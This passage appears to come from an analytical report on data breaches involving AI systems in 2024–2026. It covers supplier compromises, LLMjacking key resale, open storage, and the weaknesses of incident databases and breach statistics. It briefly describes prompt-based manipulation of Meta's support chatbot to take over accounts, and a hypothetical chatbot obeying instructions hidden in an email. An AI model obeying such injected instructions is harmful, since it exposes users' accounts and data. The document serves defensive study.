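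Batch jobs are well suited to sorting large numbers of stored chats, so one may well have left the transcripts at Fireworks. That would also explain why Notion found its customers' chats in the stolen data even though Fireworks says its live services keep nothing by default and show no sign of a leak. It would not establish who was at fault. Notion says the contract barred Fireworks from keeping the chats, and a customer with such a contract might not think to check a setting or delete old files.

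### How identifiable the chats were

Notion says under 1% of its workspaces were affected. A workspace may belong to one person or to a large company, so the number of people affected can't be worked out from that figure. For "the vast majority" of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, which are what the chatbot fetched from other software. A separate notice in Notion's help centre describes the chats as unlabelled without saying "the vast majority", so a customer who read only that notice could have missed that a minority may have been labelled.

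A chat can still identify people after the name at the top is removed. For example, someone who asked the chatbot to improve a letter to a named client has identified the client and probably their own employer. Cornelißen makes the same point about contracts and passwords. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any credentials they had entered. According to Gonzales (2026) in *Notion Breach Fallout*, Notion had also reported by 17 November that API keys for other companies' services were exposed.

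Notion gave workspace owners a list of affected members with the number of items for each, so it could work out whose chats they were despite the missing labels. This was easier for Notion than it would be for a thief, presumably because Notion could compare the transcripts with its originals. Cornelißen reports that the breach also affected data that some customers had volunteered for training experiments through an early-access programme.

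### Uber and Cursor

Two other well-known companies traced breaches to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that in both cases the attackers used Fireworks' access to reach data beyond what Fireworks held.

Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks, and it contained drivers' licence data. The attackers logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and read the data without triggering Uber's alerts. This is understandable, since an alert for every supplier login would go off constantly, but Uber could have limited the addresses from which Fireworks' credentials worked. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports a total of at least 7,870 people, based on notices in three US states. The total may be higher if drivers elsewhere were affected. Uber had found no misuse of the data when it sent the notices.

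Cursor makes a coding tool whose AI agents write and edit software. It had given Fireworks a key to a cloud storage bucket that held traces, which are detailed logs of the agents' work that can include the files they opened and the commands they ran. Cursor had not removed all the credentials from these traces, and someone used the remaining ones to tamper with a copy of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's extension store.

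The Cursor breach is the clearest published example of a leak from one stage of the AI pipeline being used to attack another. The key gave intruders access to the traces, which contained more keys, and those gave access to software that Cursor's users might install. Chen and colleagues had shown in a test environment that agents' debugging messages expose credentials; at Cursor, intruders took credentials from the company's own agent logs and used them.

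The three companies' losses differ so much because they had entrusted Fireworks with different things. Notion had sent it transcripts, Uber had given it access to an environment containing drivers' documents, and Cursor had given it a key. A customer that sent Fireworks only occasional live requests might have lost just its billing details.

### What the attackers wanted

Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. The thief sells access to expensive models at low prices, and the owner of the stolen key gets the bill. Greig quotes investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

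Fireworks was one of many targets. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and adds three more from the first days of November. Most were still investigating. Fireworks, Lightning AI and the hosting company Zeabur blamed unauthorized access to credentials. Railway, another hosting company, suspected a flaw in its build system. Warp suspected a supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

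Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which monitors customers' cloud accounts and could see what happened to some of the stolen keys. They tracked two keys that leaked through one of the platforms, which they do not name. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tried each key with a single request, during a one-minute test of keys from several organisations. The request asked for one of Anthropic's newest models and, when that failed, for a slightly older one, which worked. For days afterwards, the thief made only 14 to 120 calls a day with the keys, apparently to check that they still worked.

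On the fourth day somebody used one of the keys to find out which models it could reach. Heavy use began a few hours later. Over 30 hours the key was used for about 800,000 calls, roughly seven a second, and about 90% of them succeeded. The calls stopped when somebody disabled the key. Cancelling it during the first four days would have prevented nearly all of the cost, but the only warning in the owner's records was a small number of ordinary-looking requests.

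This is firm evidence of misuse, because it connects a theft at a supplier with later use of a customer's key. It also suggests that whoever took the transcripts and datasets from Fireworks may have mainly wanted keys, since people who resell model access look for them and stored data may contain some. The motive makes little difference to Notion's customers, because anyone who searches a chat for keys also has the rest of the chat.

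Some of the attackers used AI themselves. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents. Under this report's definitions, these would be both AI-enabled attacks and AI system breaches. An incident record with a single field for AI involvement would not distinguish the two.

### Open storage at 302.ai and DeepSeek

Unlike a breach at a supplier, open storage can expose data without an intruder. 302.ai sells access to many companies' models through a single account. In October 2026, it became known that one of its storage buckets was open, with 17.6 million files and more than 144,000 chat logs inside. Nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious found it.

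The data was therefore certainly exposed, but it may not have been breached. IBM's definition would still count the case as a breach, because the open bucket put confidential records at risk. The totals also don't show how many people were affected. The 17.6 million files could belong to far fewer people, since a single user may have created hundreds, and one chat log can contain details of several people who never used the service.

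In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming famous, researchers at Wiz found that the Chinese AI company had left a log database open to the internet without a password. They were listing the company's public web addresses when they noticed two with unusual open ports, which led to the database. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An outsider could have run commands on the database as well as read it.

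Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database within an hour, according to Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, a little over three weeks before Wiz published its findings. That date doesn't establish how long the database was exposed, because it may have collected logs before it was opened to the internet, or been open earlier and lost its older entries.

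Luttwak thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. That is reasonable, given how quickly one computer can scan the internet, but unconfirmed. The only identified visitors are Wiz's own researchers. They had no authorisation and read enough of the logs to describe them, so on a strict reading their visit alone arguably met the narrow definition of a data breach. Most people would not count it, because the researchers reported what they found and took care not to go further.

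### Stolen secrets at Hugging Face

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had accessed some of the secrets that developers had entered on the settings page, where Hugging Face advises them to put secrets.

Developers who had followed the official advice were therefore at risk, while those who had kept their keys on a private server were not. The advice was still reasonable, because anyone can read a key in public code, whereas the settings page exposed keys only to someone who had broken into Hugging Face. But a central store is a more valuable target than any one application, and the developers who relied on it could do nothing to protect it.

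The company cancelled some of its own tokens that were among the secrets, told the affected users, and recommended that people replace their keys and switch to tokens with narrower permissions. It did not explain how the intruder got in or how long they had access, and said only that it suspected the secrets had been accessed. Two years later, this is still one of the best-known AI breaches, although the public evidence shows only that the secrets may have been stolen.

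Hugging Face disclosed another intrusion in July 2026, this time into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data when it published the notice. It attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, and used AI itself to detect and reconstruct the agents' actions.

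### LiteLLM and Mercor

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP added malicious code to LiteLLM, a trusted package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM is an attractive target because the machine it runs on usually holds keys to several AI services. The group had obtained the credentials needed to publish new versions by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process.

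The two malicious versions collected cloud credentials, login keys and environment variables from any machine that ran them. A developer at the company FutureSearch discovered the problem because a mistake in the malicious code made his computer run out of memory. PyPI removed the versions within hours. Without that mistake, they might have stayed up much longer, like the package that stole Amazon credentials for more than three years.

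Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, said a week later that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the compromise. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a large amount of Mercor's data. Mercor's statement did not confirm the amount, and an extortion group has an incentive to exaggerate it.

Millions of people and automated systems download LiteLLM in an ordinary week, but far fewer victims are known. Download counts don't show who lost data, and each company that ran the package had to work out its own losses. Those that found nothing, or didn't look, generally had no reason to announce anything.

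### Incidents that are hard to label

In April 2026, an intruder got into internal systems at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reports that Vercel blamed a compromise of a "small, third-party AI tool" connected to Google Workspace, Google's email and document service. Vercel advised its customers to replace their secrets. Vercel (2026) says it completed its repairs and closed the incident on 16 October.

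Although Vercel's main business is hosting, this is an AI system breach because the attackers got in through an AI tool. The AI itself may have been irrelevant, since a calendar add-on with the same permissions could have given them the same access. But users have more reason to grant those permissions to an AI assistant, because it can't help much with email and documents it can't read.

In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API, and exported a dataset with limited identifying information about some users. OpenAI said the attacker had obtained no chats, API requests, passwords or keys. The breach affected an AI company's customers, but it does not count as an AI system breach because the data came from a web analytics service that companies outside AI might also use.

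OpenAI and Notion each correctly told customers that the intruder had not breached the company's own systems. For users, the important difference is that the stolen data included Notion AI chats in Notion's case but did not include chats in OpenAI's.

A third record can't be classified at all from its public entry. The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists a breach at Meta that affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The entry lists the type of breach only as "Other", and the attached letter is named "Meta AI Support Tool Incident". The breach happened on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May and notified people on 19 June. An AI tool clearly had some part in it, but the entry is equally compatible with an intruder manipulating the tool, an ordinary bug in the surrounding software, or someone using a stolen password.

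### How the attackers got in

Leaving out the Mixpanel and Meta cases, and the second intrusion at Hugging Face, the better-documented incidents compare as follows.

| Case | Way in | Where the data was | Data affected | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, first intrusion | Stolen internal credentials | Model provider's evaluation service | Customers' secrets | Access |
| Fireworks, second intrusion, probably including Notion | Break-in at a cloud supplier | Development machines and stored datasets | Billing data, datasets, unfinished models, chats | Access |
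| Uber | Fireworks' valid credentials | Cloud environment for a supplier | Drivers' licence data | Access; no known misuse |
| Cursor | Key issued to Fireworks | Agent traces | Credentials | Access and misuse |
| 302.ai | Open storage bucket | File store and chat logs | 17.6 million files; over 144,000 chat logs | Exposure only |
| DeepSeek | Database without a password | Logs | Over a million entries, with chats and keys | Exposure, and access by researchers |
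| Hugging Face, 2024 | Never explained | Application hosting | Developers' keys | Intrusion; theft of keys suspected |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | Malicious package versions | Machines running the package | Credentials, and possibly company data | Compromise; extent disputed |
| Vercel | Compromised third-party AI tool | Internal company systems | Possibly customers' secrets | Access |

How the attackers got in is known for eight of the nine cases. Three involved credentials, three a compromised supplier and two open storage. These groups overlap, because the credentials that opened Uber's and Cursor's data had come from a supplier, and LiteLLM's attackers needed stolen credentials to publish anything. Other people could reasonably sort the cases differently, but few would be specific to AI under any reasonable sorting. No attacker in the eight cases is known to have used a prompt injection, a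 malicious model file or a method of extracting training data from a model's answers.

A security engineer from 2015 would have recognised all of these failures and could have suggested most of the remedies. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage at Cursor, a password would have secured DeepSeek's database, and deleting old files would have left less to steal at Fireworks. The insurer could avoid the same problems with its chatbot by applying the protections it presumably already uses for its claims database.

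AI still changed both the data exposed in these breaches and the motive for attacking. Before chatbots, a company would rarely have had millions of words of employees' private questions to send to an outside firm, and agent traces did not exist at anything like today's scale. People also copied this material more freely than they would copy a customer database, perhaps because it looked like a technical by-product. Attackers can now resell a key to an AI service within hours, which makes small AI companies worth attacking even when their customers' data is of little interest.

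### Why the mix of published cases misleads

The table doesn't show how common each type of AI breach is, because each case had to meet several criteria unrelated to frequency to be included. About a quarter of the listed cases come from open storage and almost none from prompt injection, but these proportions can't be applied to AI breaches in general.

The table includes only breaches that somebody discovered. Open storage is the easiest failure for a stranger to find, and companies such as Wiz look for it partly because their discoveries bring publicity. Stolen credentials are harder to spot, as in Uber's case, and prompt injection may be harder still. If an insurer's chatbot followed an instruction hidden in a customer's email and sent a claims file to the wrong address, the log would look normal, because reading and sending emails is the chatbot's job. The absence of such cases from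 the table is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Uber had to disclose its figure of 7,870 because US states require companies to report the loss of certain personal data, such as driver's licence details. A company that loses model weights, or prompts with no names attached, may have no such duty. A breach can also create reporting duties for the company's customers. Cornelißen points out that a European company whose Notion chats contained personal data may have had to notify its own regulator within 72 hours of learning about the theft. One theft could therefore lead to many official reports or very few, depending on what people had typed.

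Finally, someone had to think each breach worth writing about. DeepSeek's database drew worldwide attention because the company was in the news that week. The same database at an unknown start-up might have received only a paragraph on a specialist site. Fireworks received more coverage once Uber and Notion were involved, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) names the company's most famous investor in its headline.

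An example with invented numbers shows how much these filters can skew the reported cases. Suppose that 100 AI system breaches happen in a year, of which 70 start with stolen credentials, 20 with open storage and 10 with prompt injection. If the public hears about 10% of the first group, half of the second and none of the third, it will hear about 7 + 10 + 0 = 17 cases. Open storage will account for 10 of the 17, or 59%, although its true share is 20%, and prompt injection will not appear at all. Collecting more cases from the same sources would reduce the random error in the 59% but would not bring it closer to the true 20%.

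The cases are not independent of one another either. Notion, Uber and Cursor were all affected because of Fireworks, so counting them separately counts one supplier's problems three times. The twelve platforms on Read and McCarthy's list may also be connected. Read and McCarthy treated the attacks as a pattern because their timing and the search for AI keys were similar, though they found no single flaw or supplier behind all of them. If one group was responsible for most of them, the October 2026 attacks are better evidence of that group's methods than of the weaknesses of AI companies in general.

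This means the insurer would be mistaken to divide its security budget in proportion to the table's rows. But Cursor's case is a good reason to find out which suppliers hold a key to the insurer's storage, what else is in the same bucket, and how quickly someone could revoke the key outside working hours.

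## Incident databases, breach notices and forensic records

The breaches at Fireworks, Mercor and Vercel are public because a company, a journalist or a regulator wrote about them. Databases, official registers and forensic archives offer a larger sample, with thousands of such cases. Whether that sample can be used to estimate how often breaches occur depends on how each case came to be included.

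### Six filters between a breach and a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public AI incident database. If a thief copied the insurer's vector store, the filters would work roughly like this:

1. Detection: someone has to notice the theft. If the store kept no access records, the insurer may never find out.
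2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. An investigator might simply note a stolen database password, much as Binance's first notice mentioned a laptop and no AI tool.
3. Recording: someone has to write the incident down, and the record has to survive. A busy administrator may just change the password and move on.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The insurer might tell only its lawyers, and some security staff admit in surveys that they have kept breaches quiet.
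5. Capture: the people or software behind the database have to find the report.
6. Scope: the incident has to fit the database's definition.

Suppose that 70% of the incidents that reach each filter get through it. The share that ends up in the database is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. The 70% is invented, and nobody knows the real rates. They surely differ from one filter to the next and from one kind of incident to another, and the differences compound. A type of breach that passes each filter 90% of the time reaches the database in 53% of cases, while one that passes 50% of the time gets there in under 2%. The first type would look 34 times as common as the second even if the two were equally frequent.

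The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. If journalists and companies became more alert to AI and each rate rose from 70% to 80%, the share of breaches recorded would rise from 12% to 26%. The database's yearly count would more than double even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore want analysts to separate three factors behind a rising count: how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. This is possible for self-driving cars in the United States, where manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose much faster, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

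Researchers tried to estimate a rate of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but gave up. One database held a single matching incident for the first year and two for the second. The total number of attacks was also unknown, because attackers don't report their failures. Estimating a breach rate for AI systems would involve the same two problems, with too few recorded cases and no known total to divide them by.

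### Volunteers and news feeds

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues described it, it held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit news stories they come across, and human editors decide whether the incidents qualify. If only a specialist security site covers a breach, its inclusion depends on a contributor happening to read that site.

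The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its entries automatically. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort each group into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. This produced 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, far more than the volunteers found.

Duplication explains part of the difference. The software processes the news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the others may become a separate incident. The October break-ins at Fireworks could easily become several entries, because they reached the news again in November through Notion and Uber. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot was linked to self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual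 cases remained.

The OECD monitor's software is supposed to exclude general articles but often doesn't. OECD's *AI Drives Majority of Global Security Breaches in 2026* is an entry for news coverage of a survey by Gigamon, which sells network monitoring. The entry's machine-written justification is that the article described AI as involved in most breaches and breaches are harmful, so the article counts as an AI incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* treats a survey by the security company Bitdefender the same way. Neither entry describes a particular breach with a victim and a date.

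The monitor's entry about Gigamon agrees with Gigamon's survey because it comes from that survey, so it can't serve as a second source to check the survey against. A rising number of entries under "digital security" could also mean that vendors had published more surveys. Both entries also deal largely with AI-enabled attacks, not breaches of AI systems.

The databases' definitions also leave it unclear whether a data theft counts as an incident. The OECD's monitor covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. When a thief copies the insurer's vector store, the chatbot hasn't malfunctioned, and its use hasn't harmed anyone in the ordinary sense, so an editor could include the theft or leave it out. The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm, which is looser but no clearer for this case.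 Both definitions are better suited to incidents in which a model visibly did something wrong.

### What listed companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these warnings with the companies' later AI incidents. They merged three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and its choices agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after.

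| Had the company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The last row's share of incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, because companies began to write about many AI risks at once after ChatGPT's release. Security vulnerabilities were among the better-covered types, with 30% to 42% of incidents undisclosed. Companies almost never mentioned harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

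The 50% figure is based on whether a company's filing had mentioned the kind of risk involved, not whether the company had reported the incident itself. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, though they may have told customers or other regulators about more.

Maine's breach register lists a "Meta AI Support Tool Incident" and gives its date, 17 April 2026, but not how it happened. One of the study's examples almost certainly describes the same event. Starting on that date, hackers used ordinary text prompts to get Meta's support chatbot to attach Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and then took the accounts over. This was a breach of an AI system, and unlike the break-ins at Fireworks or Uber, it depended on a weakness specific to AI.

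Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as disclosed both before and after it happened. Meta's annual report in January had warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", and its quarterly report of 30 April repeated the warning with some changes. But according to the Maine register, Meta didn't discover the breach until 31 May, so the April filing could not have been a response to it.

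The study's matching is generally lenient. In 89 of 94 sampled incidents that it counted as disclosed, the company's warning described the harm that occurred, but almost half of those warnings were about the company's AI as a whole. Under the most lenient test, which counts any warning about harm from AI, 26% of the incidents remain undisclosed. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study leaves out firms that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

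The more serious limit for estimating how often breaches happen is that the study includes only incidents that had already passed all six filters. A theft that neither the company nor the press mentioned can't appear in any of the four rows, so the study can't be used to estimate how many such thefts there are.

### Where an outsider can report a flaw

Companies often learn of an exposure from outsiders, as DeepSeek did from Wiz. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for an official way to report a flaw at 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by the research firm Gartner, then searched the standard file where websites list security contacts, the main platforms that pay researchers for finding flaws, and the companies' own sites.

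Ninety-six companies (36%) had no discoverable reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% ran programmes that offered payment. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. The platform sellers probably deserve more attention than they get, because customers upload training data to their platforms.

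Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They were most willing to accept reports of flaws described by their result. All nine mentions of improper access to data and all eight mentions of unauthorised actions invited reports. So did 10 of the 14 mentions of prompt injection, but only 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its own safety rules. A researcher who found a flaw like EchoLeak, which involves both prompt injection and unauthorised access to customers' data, might therefore do better to report it as unauthorised access.

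A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also accept that they may have missed some contacts, though they reasonably add that a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

The 36% refers to companies that lack a route for warnings, and these companies may never have had a breach. Still, the figure is relevant to the detection filter, since a company that outsiders can't reach will learn of fewer of its exposures. When a report gets through, the company may fix the flaw without telling the public. Piao and colleagues suggest this is one reason technical flaws may be under-represented in the AI Incident Database. Of the roughly 320 incidents there that involved companies in their sample, 11% concerned privacy,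 while 26% concerned discrimination or toxic content, which users can see for themselves.

### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

Forensic investigators see many breaches that never make the news. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, among them police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data, "not just potential exposure". Under this narrow definition, 302.ai's open storage would not count as a breach on the present evidence.

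Verizon's AI findings come from three different sorts of evidence, and only some of it has to do with the 22,000 breaches.

In the best-known finding, the median attacker sought AI's help with 15 documented techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the records came from Anthropic and covered 793 attackers who had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Because the sample included only people who had used Anthropic's Claude model, it is useful for learning what attackers ask an AI for, but not for estimating the share of breaches in which the attacker used one.

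Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of about 19,900 breaches, leaving out those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse. That figure counts attackers whether or not they used AI, but several headlines suggested that it measured AI use. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put the figure under the words "in an AI world". Reuters' headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), called these breaches AI-related, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* attached the 31% to AI-assisted attacks. Even Verizon's web page for the report gives a count of 15 techniques as "15%".

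The findings about employees come from software that detects sensitive files leaving company devices. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 45% of employees regularly used AI on those devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts their employer didn't manage. They sent source code most often. The press release describes the 45% as use of unapproved tools, but according to the summary, the figure includes approved ones. Like the claims handler's pasted customer list, these events involve no break-in and are not among the 22,000 breaches.

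Verizon's key findings contain no figure for breaches of AI systems. Such a figure would require investigators to have recorded that the attackers broke into an AI system. Verizon codes each case with a scheme called VERIS, which covers who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology* describes how coders choose each value from a fixed list. The asset list would need an entry for AI systems to make these breaches countable. Verizon's overview of VERIS mentions no such entry, but the full lists are in separate files, so one may still exist. Without it, a coder could accurately record a stolen vector store as a database, and nobody could later distinguish it from other databases.

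An entry for AI would not settle every case, because VERIS doesn't currently record the order of events, though Verizon is considering this for a future version. At Binance, the AI tool was a step between a developer's laptop and the machines that controlled the wallets. Someone coding the incident could list all the machines involved, but a later reader of the data could not tell whether the AI tool was the attackers' way in, their goal or a step in between.

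Any rate calculated from this sample would also be doubtful. Mengesha and colleagues note that the contributors change every year and that the sample includes only cases somebody reported and investigated. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the last two editions, which they attribute to noise and changing contributors, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Data got out in about 71% of Verizon's incidents (22,000 of 31,000), but this doesn't measure how likely any given firm is to be breached, because Verizon doesn't start from a list of organisations that includes ones that weren't breached.

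The 2026 edition also covers a period that ended before most of the now well-known AI breaches, including those involving LiteLLM and Vercel and the October attacks on AI developer platforms.

### What the law makes companies report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reveal breaches they would otherwise not disclose. But the four most relevant sets of rules each leave out much of what is needed to count AI system breaches.

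| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | What a count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Stolen models, code and keys with no personal data |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general models; deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Most ordinary business chatbots |
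| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | Nearly every organisation that uses AI |
| US securities rules | Companies registered with the SEC | Risks and cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Private firms and smaller breaches |

The GDPR has the widest reach and applies to insurers as well as AI companies. An organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The duty depends on what data was lost. The notice doesn't have to identify which part of the AI pipeline the data leaked from, so the theft of a vector store could lead to the same notice as the theft of paper files.

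The AI Act applies specifically to AI, but its incident reports would be hard to combine. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those on the most powerful general models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one is required to combine or publish them. They also find that the Act's definition of a serious incident omits many harms that most people would call serious. Few reports about high-risk systems are likely soon, because an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

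California's law is the closest match in subject because it names security breaches among the events that developers have to report. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Both apply only to companies that build the most advanced models, so a theft from the insurer's chatbot would fall outside them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires the reports to be public. As of May 2026, they had found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

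SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a registered company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. These reports are public, and Allmendinger and colleagues mention a proposal to use the same form for AI incidents. But the larger the company, the larger a breach has to be to count as material. For example, the stolen licence details probably matter very little to Uber's share price, even though they matter a great deal to its drivers.

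None of these rules would produce a count of AI system breaches in their current form. GDPR breach notices could come closest if regulators added a question about whether the data had left through an AI system. Some companies would not know the answer by the 72-hour reporting deadline, and some would never know. Regulators would also have to agree on which leaks the question covered. Singapore's data protection commission, for instance, classed the Bee Cheng Hiang leak as AI-related, although nobody had broken into an AI system.

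## IBM's annual study of breached organisations

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, has interviewed breached organisations since 2005 for an annual study of what data breaches cost, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. The interviewers don't record company names, so a company may describe a breach it had no duty to report. The 2025 edition was the first to include questions about breaches of organisations' own AI systems. That year 13% of the organisations reported one, and 21% did in 2026.

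### How Ponemon chooses organisations

According to IBM, Ponemon recruited 600 organisations in 17 industries for the 2025 edition, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches first-hand, such as security chiefs, finance controllers and heads of operations. *Policy without control* (2026), Emerging Europe's critical reading of the 2026 edition, gives that year's totals as 602 organisations and 3,558 interviews.

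Every organisation in the study has had a breach, because one that hadn't would have no costs to report. Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches when it calculates the average cost. The 2026 breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), much the same range as in 2025. These limits suit a study of costs but exclude some important AI breaches. A thief who copied only the insurer's model file might have taken no customer records. The 17.6 million files in 302.ai's open bucket would probably exceed the upper limit.

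Ponemon recruits a new sample of organisations each year, so the 13% and the 21% describe two different groups. It matches each sample to earlier ones by industry, headcount, location and size of breach, so a change in the mix of industries shouldn't affect the results much.

### A share of breached organisations

IBM (2025) headlined a press statement "13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications". A year later, IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%. Both figures are shares of the breached organisations in IBM's study. The press statements describe this sample further down, but their headlines leave out the word "breached", so a reader could easily conclude that one in five of all organisations has had an AI system breached.

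The chance that an organisation has an AI breach in a given year is the product of two numbers:

share of all organisations with an AI breach = (share of all organisations with any breach) × (share of those breaches that involved AI).

Ponemon's study estimates only the second number. If 10% of all organisations had a breach of the kind Ponemon studies, the 2025 result would mean that 0.10 × 0.13 = 1.3% of all organisations had an AI breach. Other assumptions give quite different answers.

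| Assumed share of all organisations breached in a year | With an AI breach, at 13% | With an AI breach, at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 6.3% |

Nothing in the study helps to choose between these rows, because Ponemon interviews nobody at organisations without a breach.

For the same reason, the rise from 13% to 21% is a change in the mix of breaches, not necessarily in risk. Suppose 1,000 organisations had a breach in one year and 130 of them had an AI breach. If those 130 stayed constant while the other breaches fell from 870 to 489, the AI share would rise to 21%. A fall that steep is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the 21% as a share "of all breaches". That is fair for the 602 breaches in the sample,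 but readers may take it to mean all breaches everywhere.

IBM's wording also leaves some doubt about what respondents were counting. The 2025 report describes the 13% as organisations with a security incident on an AI model or application "that resulted in a breach", which suggests that the breach began with the AI system. Its wording for the unsure organisations is looser, saying they did not know whether their breach "involved" an AI incident. The AI tool at Binance was a step in the middle of the attack, so it would fit the looser wording better.

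### What happened to the data

The detailed figures rest on few cases. In 2025, 13% of 600 organisations is 78. Of those, 31% reported unauthorised access to sensitive data, which is about 24 organisations, or 4% of the sample. These 24 most clearly had a data breach in the narrow sense through an AI system. If 10% of all organisations had a breach that year, that 4% would correspond to about 0.4% of all organisations.

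IBM's 2025 press statement gives a much higher figure, that 60% of the AI incidents "led to compromised data". The full report lists five effects, and respondents could choose more than one:

| Effect of the AI incident | Share of the 78 | Organisations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Operational disruption | 31% | 24 |
| Unauthorised access to sensitive data | 31% | 24 |
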